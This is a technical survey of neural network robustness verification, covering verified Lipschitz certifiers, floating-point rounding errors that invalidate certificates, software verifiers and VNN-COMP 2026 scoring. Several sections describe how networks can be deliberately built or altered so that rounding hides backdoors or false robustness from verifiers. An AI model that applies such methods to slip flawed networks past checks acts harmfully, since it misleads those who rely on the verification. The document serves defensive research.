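| Hidden neurons | 1,024 | 1,664 | 1,536 |
| Radius | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Accuracy | 98.4% | 89.1% | 57.7% |
| Certified accuracy, unverified program | 95.41% | 79.57% | 36.17% |
| Certified accuracy, Dafny program | 95.40% | 79.54% | 35.95% |
| Time to compute the constants | 17 minutes | 20 minutes | 19 hours |

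The program computes the constants once per network. Each image then takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network. The verified program accepts almost as many images as the unverified one, so exact arithmetic and upper bounds reduce certified accuracy very little.

The restriction to simple networks lowers certified accuracy much more. The program handles only fully connected ReLU layers without added constants, although Tobler and colleagues say that adding the constants would be straightforward. They quote 78.1% as the best certified accuracy of unverified methods on CIFAR-10 at the same radius, which is more than twice their own figure. They suggest that fully connected ReLU networks may lack the capacity for this task.

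The networks also need special training. If each of eight layers can double a distance, together they can multiply it by 256, and a margin of 1 certifies a radius below 0.004. Leino and colleagues' training procedure therefore penalises large constants. It adds a "not certified" class, which gets the highest score whenever the margin is too small for the radius. All three networks in the table were trained this way.

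Even then, using one constant for all inputs gives a coarse bound. Attacks on the CIFAR-10 network show that it is not robust on at least 33.4% of the test images, and the certifier accepts 46.1%. For the remaining 20.5%, nobody knows whether the network lacks robustness or the bound is too loose to prove it.

### When the network rounds

The theorem proved in Dafny describes a network that computes with real numbers. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found that the slack in the bounds doesn't absorb the rounding errors of a network run in floating point. For each of the three classifiers, a search produced 30 certified inputs with a differently classified input inside the certified radius, though these radii were at most about 0.000002. At the radii in the table, a search among test images found no false certificates for the original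 networks. It found some after Murray added a large number to every neuron of the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. This change magnifies rounding errors but leaves the Lipschitz constants unchanged.

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because a function that rounds has no Lipschitz constant. Rounding to whole numbers sends 0.49 to 0 and 0.51 to 1, and inputs even closer to 0.5 still give outputs that differ by 1. Murray therefore keeps the constant for the real-number network and accounts for rounding separately. The new test is

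m - Lε - E₁ - E₂ > 0,

where m is now the margin that the rounded network reports. E₁ bounds its error at the given input, and E₂ bounds the error at any input in the ball. The argument goes from the rounded margin to the exact one at the given input, uses the Lipschitz constant to reach the other input, and goes back to the rounded margin there. In the earlier example, the rival with margin 1.5 and constant 3 leaves 1.5 - 1.2 = 0.3 at radius 0.4, so E₁ and E₂ must add up to less than 0.3.

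The error bounds accumulate layer by layer. If the error in a layer's input is at most D, the error in its output is at most αD + β, where α is slightly more than the layer's norm and β covers the layer's own rounding, which grows with the size of the numbers involved. The certifier also has to show at each layer that no input in the ball produces a value too large for the format, since the error formulas do not hold otherwise.

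These bounds assume the worst at every layer. Before deployment, engineers can also run the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measure how far the 32-bit values differ from it. As 64-bit errors are tiny, the measurement gives a much tighter bound that is still valid. Certified accuracy for 32-bit networks then changes as follows:

| Network | Ignoring rounding | With rounding | With rounding and measurements |
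|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes of characters | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes of characters | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its images have more pixel values. The numbers entering the network are therefore large compared with the radius, and the rounding errors grow with them. The network's size does not explain the loss, since the network for 62 classes has the same hidden layers. The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

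Murray also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven bound on its rounding error. Computing the constants for CIFAR-10 now takes 19.5 seconds instead of 19 hours, though on a newer computer, and each image takes 2 to 16 milliseconds. ERAN, an older verifier that can also account for rounding, certifies 41.26% on CIFAR-10 when it ignores 32-bit rounding but only 3.00% when it accounts for most of that rounding. ERAN's guarantee is weaker than Murray's because it covers only a box inside Murray's ball.

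Murray proved the theory behind this faster, more realistic certifier in Rocq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to help develop both. Rocq checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, so a reader has to inspect only the definitions, assumptions and theorem statements. The Python has no such check. Its real-number part reproduces the Dafny program's results on the three image classifiers, but the only support for the rounding part is an audit. So far, verified code is available only for an idealised network, and users have only verified mathematics for the network they run.

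### Automatic proofs for bounding rules

Bound propagation libraries are harder to verify in full because they are large and change often. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) proves only that the rules for computing the bounds are sound. Its tool, ProveSound, reads rules written in a small language from *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024), in which a certifier takes tens of lines instead of thousands.

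For a ReLU with input z between l and u, where l < 0 < u, CROWN uses the line u(z - l)/(u - l) as an upper bound. ProveSound treats l, u and z as unknowns and uses Z3, an SMT solver like cvc5, to search for values within these ranges where ReLU(z) exceeds this line. There are none, so the rule is sound wherever it occurs. If a programmer had typed z + l instead of z - l, the values l = -1, u = 1 and z = 1 would expose the mistake, because the line gives 0 and the ReLU gives 1.

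A rule may also use the bounds of other neurons. ProveSound adds only the neurons that the rule refers to, and assumes nothing about the rest of the network. Rules that trace a bound back through many layers contain a loop, and the user has to supply a condition that stays true at every step of it. The result covers networks of any depth, but only up to a chosen layer width.

ProveSound verified the rules of several established methods, including interval bounds and CROWN. Verifying CROWN's ReLU rule took about 1.5 seconds, and verifying its rule for weighted sums took 15 minutes for layers of up to 2,048 neurons. ProveSound can also prove a family of rules at once, such as the lower line αz for every α between 0 and 1. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) uses this kind of check to filter rules that language models propose. The generated rules were as precise as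 handwritten ones where those existed.

These proofs assume exact real arithmetic and don't cover the certifier's code, so a certifier that uses only proven rules can still return a wrong bound because of a rounding error or a bug. Singh and colleagues also leave out functions such as the sigmoid, for which the solver's problem may be undecidable.

### Verified certifier or checked certificate

The Dafny certifier and the Imandra checker for Marabou's proofs are the clearest examples of the two designs:

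| | Dafny certifier | Marabou with the Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|
| Main things to trust | Dafny and its compiler, three assumed facts, the code that reads in the weights and scores | Imandra and its compiler, the code that reads in the proof, Marabou's translation of the network |
| Cost per query | 8 milliseconds, after 17 minutes to 19 hours per network | about 5 seconds to solve and 25 to check |
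| Networks tested | 1,024 to 1,664 hidden neurons, specially trained | 32 and 137 ReLUs |
| If the simple bound fails | no answer | Marabou splits cases and continues |

The Dafny design has one clear advantage in its trusted base. Its theorem defines the network directly as a list of weight matrices, whereas Imandra's theorem starts from rows and bounds that Marabou produces. However, Dafny's theorem also assumes exact scores, and in practice the network rounds when it computes them.

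The certifier takes less work overall than Marabou when there are many inputs. It performs only one subtraction and one multiplication per rival class, whereas Marabou can keep splitting until it finds either a proof or a counterexample. Marabou can therefore, in principle, settle queries that a global constant cannot. It can also handle networks that were not trained for certification.

Certificates also make it easier to improve the search. Marabou's developers can change how it chooses splits without changing the checker's proof, as long as the output format stays the same. Any change to the Dafny certifier's method needs a new proof, and Murray's faster version still has no proof for its code. Users can also run a second, independent checker on a certificate, but the Dafny program gives them only an answer, with no certificate to check.

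The two designs can work together. The soundness proof for a certificate checker needs a theorem for each bounding rule, the kind of statement ProveSound proves automatically. In TorchLean, George and colleagues already combine proved interval bounds with checks on bounds from outside tools.

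## Certified networks run in floating-point arithmetic

A valid certificate shows that the margin is positive when real numbers flow through the network. The deployed program computes in floating point, and its margin can have the opposite sign. Suppose that at some input in the box the margin comes down to the sum

2⁵³ + 1 - 2⁵³ - 0.75.

The exact value of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ − 0.75 is 0.25. Double precision has 53 significant bits, so just above 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) it can represent only even whole numbers. A program that adds from left to right rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³, gets 0 after subtracting 2⁵³ and ends at -0.75. It therefore picks the wrong class, even though the proof is correct. A program that cancels the two large numbers first gets 0.25.

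Rounding can also break a function's mathematical properties when its inputs are of ordinary size. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|). SoftSign never decreases over the real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, because 1 + x rounds up before the division. A proof that relies on SoftSign being non-decreasing is therefore wrong for the 32-bit code, even though it is correct over the real numbers.

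### Certified images that PyTorch misclassifies

Verifiers had occasionally given wrong answers on large benchmarks before anyone tried to cause such errors on purpose. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) deliberately caused them in MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the query into a mixed-integer linear program and passes it to Gurobi. They used robustly trained classifiers for digits and small photographs, and did not change the weights.

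One attack on MIPVerify looks for inputs that the verifier only just proves robust. It dims an image until MIPVerify certifies it at one brightness but not at a brightness about one ten-millionth lower. MIPVerify's own search then finds the point in the box of allowed perturbations where the correct class's score leads by the smallest margin. That margin is so close to zero that rounding can decide its sign, and random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels can be enough to make PyTorch return a different class.

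Practically every network has images at which it is robust by only a tiny margin. The smallest margin in the box around an image varies continuously as the centre of the box moves. It is positive where the network is robust and negative at an input from another class, so between the two it takes arbitrarily small positive values. A complete verifier has to certify the network at those points too, and even a tiny rounding error in the program that runs the network can then make the certificate wrong.

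PyTorch can compute a convolution in several ways, and Jia and Rinard tried two on CPUs and three on GPUs. Each method rounds differently, so they had to search for misclassified images separately for each. The same network file therefore produces slightly different classifiers depending on which method is used.

An attacker who can also choose the weights can deceive a verifier more easily. Jia and Rinard misled the bound-propagation method CROWN this way. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to exploit rounding to build networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. The verifier misses a backdoor in these networks, a hidden behaviour that a particular kind of input triggers. This matters to anyone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

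### Theoretical and practical soundness

Rounding occurs in both the verifier and the network. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding accounts for rounding in the verifier by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact value. In 2025, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity argued in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the full-precision output, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed program can produce.

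The difference comes from the deployment environment, which includes the number format and the order of operations. A GPU splits long sums among many processing units, and the order in which it combines the parts can change between runs. The same program may then give different outputs for the same input.

The sum from the beginning of this section shows the problem. For each order of addition, the table gives the result in double precision and the interval that a verifier obtains with outward rounding in that order:

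| Order of addition | Result | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| ((2⁵³ + 1) - 0.75) - 2⁵³ | -1 | [-1, 2] |
| ((2⁵³ + 1) - 2⁵³) - 0.75 | -0.75 | [-0.75, 1.25] |
| (2⁵³ + (1 - 0.75)) - 2⁵³ | 0 | [0, 2] |
| ((2⁵³ - 2⁵³) + 1) - 0.75 | 0.25 | [0.25, 0.25] |

Every interval contains the exact value, 0.25, so all four calculations are theoretically sound. Every interval also contains the result in its own row. But a verifier that adds in the order of the last row certifies a margin of 0.25, while a program that adds in the order of the first row computes -1.

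Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the deployed program always uses one known calculation order and the verifier uses the same one. They also prove that if the environment permits every mathematically correct order, then for any fixed rounding mode there are a calculation order and an input for which the verifier's interval misses some possible output. The verifier could get a valid lower limit by using the order that minimises the program's output, but it would have to find that order first. Four numbers can be added in 15 ways and ten numbers in more than 34 million, and one neuron in a digit classifier may add up 784 products. They argue that practical soundness is computationally much harder to achieve than theoretical soundness.

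The team also tested the argument on existing verifiers. It built networks with a small extra calculation that affects the classification and whose result depends on the number format or the order of summation. These networks behave well under the arithmetic the verifier assumes but misclassify inputs in production. The environment triggers the errors, so the inputs need not look unusual. Every verifier the team tested was vulnerable. This shows that the tools are not sound in practice, but the test does not estimate how often an honestly trained network fails, because the team designed these networks to deceive the verifiers.

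### What exact arithmetic in the checker can detect

Whether a certificate checker helps depends on which program made the error. If a network has a counterexample even in exact arithmetic, no valid certificate exists. A sound checker that uses exact arithmetic, such as the one in Imandra, must therefore reject any certificate from a verifier that missed the counterexample because of rounding. It will likewise reject a certificate for a network that has a backdoor in exact arithmetic, provided that the query describes the network correctly.

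If the exact network is robust and only the running program fails, a valid certificate may well exist, and the checker should accept it. Extra precision in the checker cannot reveal the failure. For the sum above, exact arithmetic gives 0.25 in every order, never -0.75 or -1. Running the network on the original input may not reveal the failure either, because it can occur at another input in the box.

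A certificate can cover these failures if it proves a stronger property. Let E be an upper bound on the margin's rounding error over all inputs in the box. If the exact margin m is always greater than E, the computed margin is always positive. The verifier can then search for a proof of m > E instead of m > 0, and the checker can check it with the same exact arithmetic. Murray's repaired Lipschitz certifier uses the same idea. Users must also trust the derivation of E and its description of the program's arithmetic. In the example, the exact margin is 0.25 but the computed margin may be as low as -1, so E would have to be at least 1.25 and the margin would fail the stricter test.

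### Networks that nobody built to deceive

Murray's experiments give the most direct evidence about honestly trained networks. The tiny radii at which he found false certificates depend on the number format:

| Format | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 16-bit | 0.0004 to 0.009 |

At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, he found none for the test images in 32-bit arithmetic. The search allowed only pixel values that an 8-bit image file can store, and it could have missed some, so it does not prove that all the certificates hold.

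The result is plausible because, for an ordinary certificate, most test images pass with margin to spare and the Lipschitz bound overestimates how far the margin can fall. The classification can change only if the rounding errors at the two images together exceed the sum of the spare margin and the overestimate. A complete verifier has no such overestimate, since it computes the smallest margin as exactly as its arithmetic allows. Jia and Rinard removed the spare margin by choosing images with almost none left.

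The networks that Murray manipulated fared worse. He added a large constant and then cancelled it, which makes no difference in real arithmetic, so a certifier that assumes real arithmetic cannot distinguish the manipulated networks from the originals. In the digit classifier, the constant was one million, and 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 1/16 apart. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but the search refuted 24 of those certificates. It refuted 204 (2.5%) for the manipulated clothing classifier and 370 (7.9%) for the one trained on photographs of objects.

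Rounding can also remove a counterexample. Manino and colleagues translated controllers and other small networks from VNN-COMP into C and reran the counterexamples that verifiers had reported. For 2 of the 208 properties with a known violation, none of the reported counterexamples worked on the C code, even though nobody had designed the networks to cause such failures. The team had no comparable test for the properties that verifiers had proved, so the experiment does not measure how many of those proofs fail for the C code.

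There is thus no known case of rounding making one of these Lipschitz certificates false for an ordinary test image at the usual radii, when the network comes from a trusted source and runs in 32-bit arithmetic. That evidence covers three fully connected classifiers. It doesn't extend to 16-bit formats, where false certificates reach radii thousands of times larger, or to networks whose weights an adversary could have chosen.

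### Bounds for any order, or a fixed order

One reply is to bound the program's rounding error without assuming an order. Murray uses a standard result from numerical analysis for a sum of n products. Apart from a tiny term for numbers near zero, the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

((1 + u)ⁿ - 1) × (sum of the absolute values of the products).

Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision, 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit and 2⁻¹¹ in 16-bit arithmetic. The bound holds for any order of addition. For the four terms in the example, the bound is about 8 because the two large numbers dominate the sum of absolute values. No certifier that uses this bound would therefore accept the margin of 0.25.

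For 784 products of ordinary size, the first factor is about 0.00005 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 0.47 in 16-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, the possible error is therefore almost half the sum of the absolute values, which makes bounds of this kind useless. The bound does not account for rounding errors cancelling in practice, and it would be just as large if the program added the products in the best possible order.

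Accounting for rounding can also make a more precise method ineffective, as ERAN's result on CIFAR-10 showed. GPUPoly, the GPU version of ERAN's bound-propagation method, adds a rounding allowance to each product in its analysis, and these allowances compound from layer to layer. Murray ran GPUPoly on five image classifiers. Its certified accuracy was between 41% and 97% when the analysis left out the network's rounding. In GPUPoly's own 32-bit mode, certified accuracy was 90% on the digit classifier and at most 0.02% on the other four.

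A bound that holds for every order of addition still doesn't cover everything that software does to a sum. The Winograd algorithm, one of the five implementations that Jia and Rinard tested, computes convolutions with fewer and different products, so it changes more than the order of addition. Some programs also replace extremely small numbers with zero. Because TensorFlow does this in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray ran his networks in another library and tested whether it followed the rules his main theory assumes. He extended the theory on paper to cover programs that replace small numbers with zero, but left operations that a chip merges into one step to future work.

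*On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) announced two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, meant to handle changes in the order of operations. In his slides, Szász describes the approach as the only one that can bound the error behind the 2025 backdoors. The work was still awaiting publication in February 2026, and the slides give no measurements of speed or precision.

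The alternative is to fix the environment so that the deployed program always adds in one known order. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that a verifier that uses outward rounding in the same order is then practically sound. The verifier no longer has to search over orders, but the certificate depends on the exact software and hardware. A library update that changes the order of a sum could invalidate the certificate even if the network file stays the same. Fixing the order may also rule out faster parallel code. An ONNX file does not fix the order, because the format does not prescribe one.

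Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding floating point by using quantised networks, which calculate with small integers. Integer addition does not round, so adding numbers in any order gives the same result unless a number overflows. Quantisation can reduce accuracy, however, and Szász notes that many studies have found considerable losses from converting networks to lower precision.

### Verifying the code itself

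A C program specifies its number formats and order of operations. Software verifiers, which look for errors in programs, can model these details down to the bit. These verifiers had already found bugs in industrial code, so Manino and colleagues tested whether they could also handle neural networks.

The team's benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 examples. Each is a self-contained C file with a property, which holds in 450 files and fails in 462. The examples range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. For functions with one input, the team often determined whether the property holds by trying every possible 32-bit input. Other examples were built so that the answer is known. Some of these are networks that encode logic puzzles, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete.

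Eight software verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per example:

| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average the tools answered 11% of the examples correctly and 3% incorrectly. Most of the errors were false alarms, but PeSCo's ten errors were dangerous because it declared networks safe that have a counterexample. The team points out that a correct answer can also be luck, because safe and unsafe examples are about equally common.

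The tools did best on single layers with two to ten inputs, where they solved 42% of examples on average. The average success rate was below 10% for every group of complete networks, including 3% for the controllers from VNN-COMP and zero for another VNN-COMP group. ESBMC, the most successful tool that gave no wrong answers, solved 16 of 108 examples with a built-in Lipschitz bound, and ten of those 16 had layers four neurons wide. Murray's smallest classifier has 216,000 parameters, more than any network in the benchmark.

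Mathematical functions such as the exponential cause further trouble because the C standard leaves their exact results to each implementation. A verifier therefore has to assume what the deployed library will return. The team supplied the source code of one such library, MUSL, for the 180 examples that need these functions. This removed almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong answers on those examples. CPAChecker and PeSCo answered more of them than before, but most of their answers were wrong.

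Software verifiers also have bugs. When the team ran old versions of ESBMC on the benchmark, those from 2022 and 2023 gave up to 295 wrong answers. The cause was a mistake in a proof method unrelated to neural networks. ESBMC's developers had not noticed the mistake until they had the first version of the benchmark. The 2024 version gave no wrong answers. The 2025 version solved 231 examples but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 and got none wrong.

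SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, requires each tool to supply a witness, a file that supports its answer, and deducts points if validation fails. Manino and colleagues warn that the validators, which are themselves specialised software verifiers, can also be wrong about floating-point code. They therefore judged the tools against the known answers instead of using the validators.

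## VNN-COMP 2026: ranking verifiers that supply no proofs

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, ranks tools by how many queries they answer correctly, although for most queries nobody knows the correct answer in advance. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they have no comparable check for an UNSAT answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how the latest edition handled this and reports the results of 13 tools.

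### How the competition decides who is right

The organisers run every tool themselves, with a time limit for each query. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for an incorrect one, and gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. These values were the same in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080. A tool with negative points on a benchmark scores 0 for it.

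When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample. If it doesn't, it is judged wrong, so an UNSAT answer stands unless some tool refutes it. In the running example, where the margin is 0.25 on the whole box, a tool that answers SAT loses 150 points because no input it could submit would be a valid counterexample. A tool that answers UNSAT after trying ten random inputs earns the same 10 points as one that splits the cases and proves the bound.

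The penalty discourages guessing only where some tool is likely enough to find a counterexample. If that probability is q, guessing UNSAT earns 10(1 - q) - 150q points on average, which is positive whenever q is below 1/16. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score on queries where attacks rarely succeed, whether or not the network is robust.

### Counterexamples close to the boundary

Earlier editions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, but this also changed the property being tested. Suppose the box is [-1, 1] and the margin is 1.00002 - x. The smallest margin in the box is 0.00002, so the network is robust. At x = 1.00005, just outside the box, the margin is -0.00003. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, the organisers would have to accept this input as a counterexample, and also accept a correct proof that the box contains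 none.

In 2026 the input must satisfy the constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on it in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files, and ignore whatever output the tool reported. There are three possible results:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the tool earns 10 points, and every tool that answered UNSAT loses 150.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns 10 points, but UNSAT answers from other tools stand.
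- Otherwise, the answer counts as incorrect.

In the example, x = 1.00005 now fails. But x = 1 has a margin of 0.00002 and falls into the middle category, so a tool can earn full points for a "counterexample" to a property that holds. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may change category on another machine or software version. Fixing the version gives a reproducible verdict, which still depends on the implementation.

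### What VNN-LIB 2.0 fixed

The competition also adopted a new version of VNN-LIB, the format for specifying properties. Version 1.0 had neither a well-defined syntax nor a standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and strict typing, and comes with parsers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. Two tools that use these parsers should at least agree on how to read a file.

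Version 2.0 can also express properties that version 1.0 could not. Monotonicity, for example, compares a network's outputs at two different inputs, so the file has to refer to the same network twice. Benchmark authors had worked around such limits by moving part of the property into the network. For a network that predicts power grid settings, they added layers with sines and cosines that compute how far each prediction breaks the grid's physical constraints. For an aircraft taxiing controller whose permitted outputs depend on its inputs, they extended the network to pass its inputs through to the output. A proof for such a benchmark is about the extended network. Version 2.0 supports nonlinear operations and properties that span several networks, so it should make some of these additions unnecessary.

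Every benchmark in the main track came in both versions, and tools fell back on 1.0 when they did not support something in 2.0. The organisers want to use only 2.0 next year. Benchmark authors still have to negate each property by hand, because the competition's files describe the conditions a counterexample must meet.

### The results

These are the results on the main track, with a maximum possible score of 2,400:

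| Tool | Score | UNSAT | SAT | Incorrect, or counterexample missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
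| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The last column combines a dangerous error, declaring a network robust when it isn't, with a clerical one, submitting a faulty counterexample file for a correctly reported violation. Both carry a 150-point penalty.

Agate's 955 penalties are mostly clerical. David Shriver, who entered it as an early prototype, explains that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. This fits the results on safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark, where the best tools found 662 counterexamples and Agate received 661 penalties. On three other benchmarks, Agate received more penalties than any tool found counterexamples, so some of its SAT claims were probably wrong for another reason. The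 penalties provide almost no evidence about whether Agate's UNSAT answers are sound.

NeuralSAT's 94 penalties are harder to interpret. It received 86 of them on safeNLP, where it also had 573 valid counterexamples. These add up to 659, close to the 662 counterexamples that exist, which suggests that the penalties were for faulty counterexamples, but the table isn't enough to confirm this. The 86 penalties reduced NeuralSAT's score on safeNLP to 0. If it had left those queries unanswered, it would have finished just ahead of PyRAT.

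### UNSAT answers that are not proofs

The UNSAT column also mixes different kinds of answer. SobolBox treats the network as a black box, running it on a spread of sample inputs and using optimisers to push the outputs as high and as low as it can. It answers UNSAT if the range it finds contains no violation. This proves nothing, because the true range may be wider, and the tool's own description calls its UNSAT answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition nevertheless credited SobolBox with 204 UNSAT answers.

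On most benchmarks this drew no penalty. SobolBox tied for first place on the taxiing benchmark with 59 UNSAT answers. Its two penalties came on a benchmark of networks that generate road images and reduced its score there to 0. It also had nine UNSAT answers on that benchmark that nobody refuted, one more than any other tool. The ninth may well be correct, but it got credit because a search for a counterexample failed.

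NNV, in fifth place, computes guaranteed bounds for most queries but also has a method with only probabilistic guarantees for larger networks. Its 1,028 UNSAT answers may therefore include some that hold only with high probability, and the table doesn't separate them.

Unrefuted answers strongly affected the scores on the vision transformer benchmark, which uses small image classifiers built on transformers, the architecture behind language models. ACT answered UNSAT on all 200 queries. αβ-CROWN came next with 123, which earned it 61.5 points instead of the 100 it would have received if ACT had not taken part. No tool found a counterexample for any of the 200 queries, but this is weak evidence that ACT was right, because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the queries for which an attack could find one. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

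Marabou also reached 100% on this benchmark in 2023, but *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that its answers later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. ACT may have found a better method, and Ladner and colleagues do not comment on its result. A certificate for each of the 200 answers would settle whether they are sound.

### Vibecheck, the verifier that an AI agent wrote

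Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University entered Vibecheck, which they describe as "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI model writes from instructions in ordinary language. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with the model Opus 4.8, over two months. The result combines bound propagation, mixed-integer programming, optimised slopes like those of α-CROWN and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU. (Bak also co-wrote the competition report, as did developers of several other entries. The organisers publish the result files and the scoring scripts.)

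In their entry, Wehbe and Bak list these techniques and refer to a blog post for the development process, but they do not say how they tested the code for correctness. The competition report's evidence of Vibecheck's correctness is therefore its record in the competition. It received no penalty on any benchmark in either track, while αβ-CROWN, which has years of research behind it, received one.

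This record is some evidence for Vibecheck's UNSAT answers because a strong rival, αβ-CROWN, also settled most of the same queries. The results for individual benchmarks imply that it settled at least 1,750 of the 1,947 queries on which Vibecheck answered UNSAT. If αβ-CROWN had found an exact counterexample on any of them, Vibecheck would have lost 150 points. Vibecheck did not have more UNSAT answers than αβ-CROWN in any main-track benchmark, so there is no sign of the unexplained lead that ACT has on transformers.

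Agreement between the two tools is weaker evidence if they can share a mistake. Both rely on bound propagation with optimised slopes, so an error in that method or in how they treat rounding could affect both. The 1,161 counterexamples also provide little evidence that Vibecheck's UNSAT answers are correct. Verifiers usually attack the network first and compute bounds only if the attack fails, so they can find easy counterexamples without running the code that produces UNSAT answers.

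### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to get past this first attack. They train small networks that misclassify a chosen input but are correct almost everywhere around it. A verifier that reports robustness around that input must have a bug, whatever results the other tools give.

For each network, Zhou and colleagues draw 20 random points with random labels and plant a counterexample near ten of them, close to the edge of the permitted box. The other ten have none, so developers cannot assume that every query has a counterexample. The training objective has two parts. The first makes the network choose a wrong class at each planted input. It does not reward a lead of more than 0.01, because a larger lead would make the counterexample easier to find. The second is adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the network and trains it to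 classify the attacked inputs correctly. The two parts conflict so much that training on a new attack tends to undo the effect of earlier ones, so the researchers keep the attacks from the latest 300 rounds and train on all of them.

They then attack each network much harder, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a second suite of attacks, and keep only the planted counterexamples that these attacks fail to find. This left 206 counterexamples across 26 networks. In the two networks they measured, a change of less than 0.001 per coordinate was enough on average to turn a planted counterexample back into a correctly classified input, so an attack has to hit a tiny region.

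The tests exposed errors in three verifiers:

| Verifier | Type of network | False UNSAT answers |
|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh activation | 10 of 18 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | transformer | 19 of 20 |

The figures for αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT are from runs in which the tools split on neurons. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, though neither supported the transformers.

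αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. An average pooling layer replaces each small window of an image with its average. The window can move by its full width each time or by less, in which case the windows overlap. auto_LiRPA assumed that it always moves by its full width and gave no warning when it did not, so its bounds belonged to a different network. The developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The αβ-CROWN code with the bug was the version entered in the 2024 competition. If the organisers had compared only these two tools, they would have seen perfect agreement on wrong answers. Marabou's developers suspect its interaction with a component of Gurobi, but the cause of those errors remains unknown.

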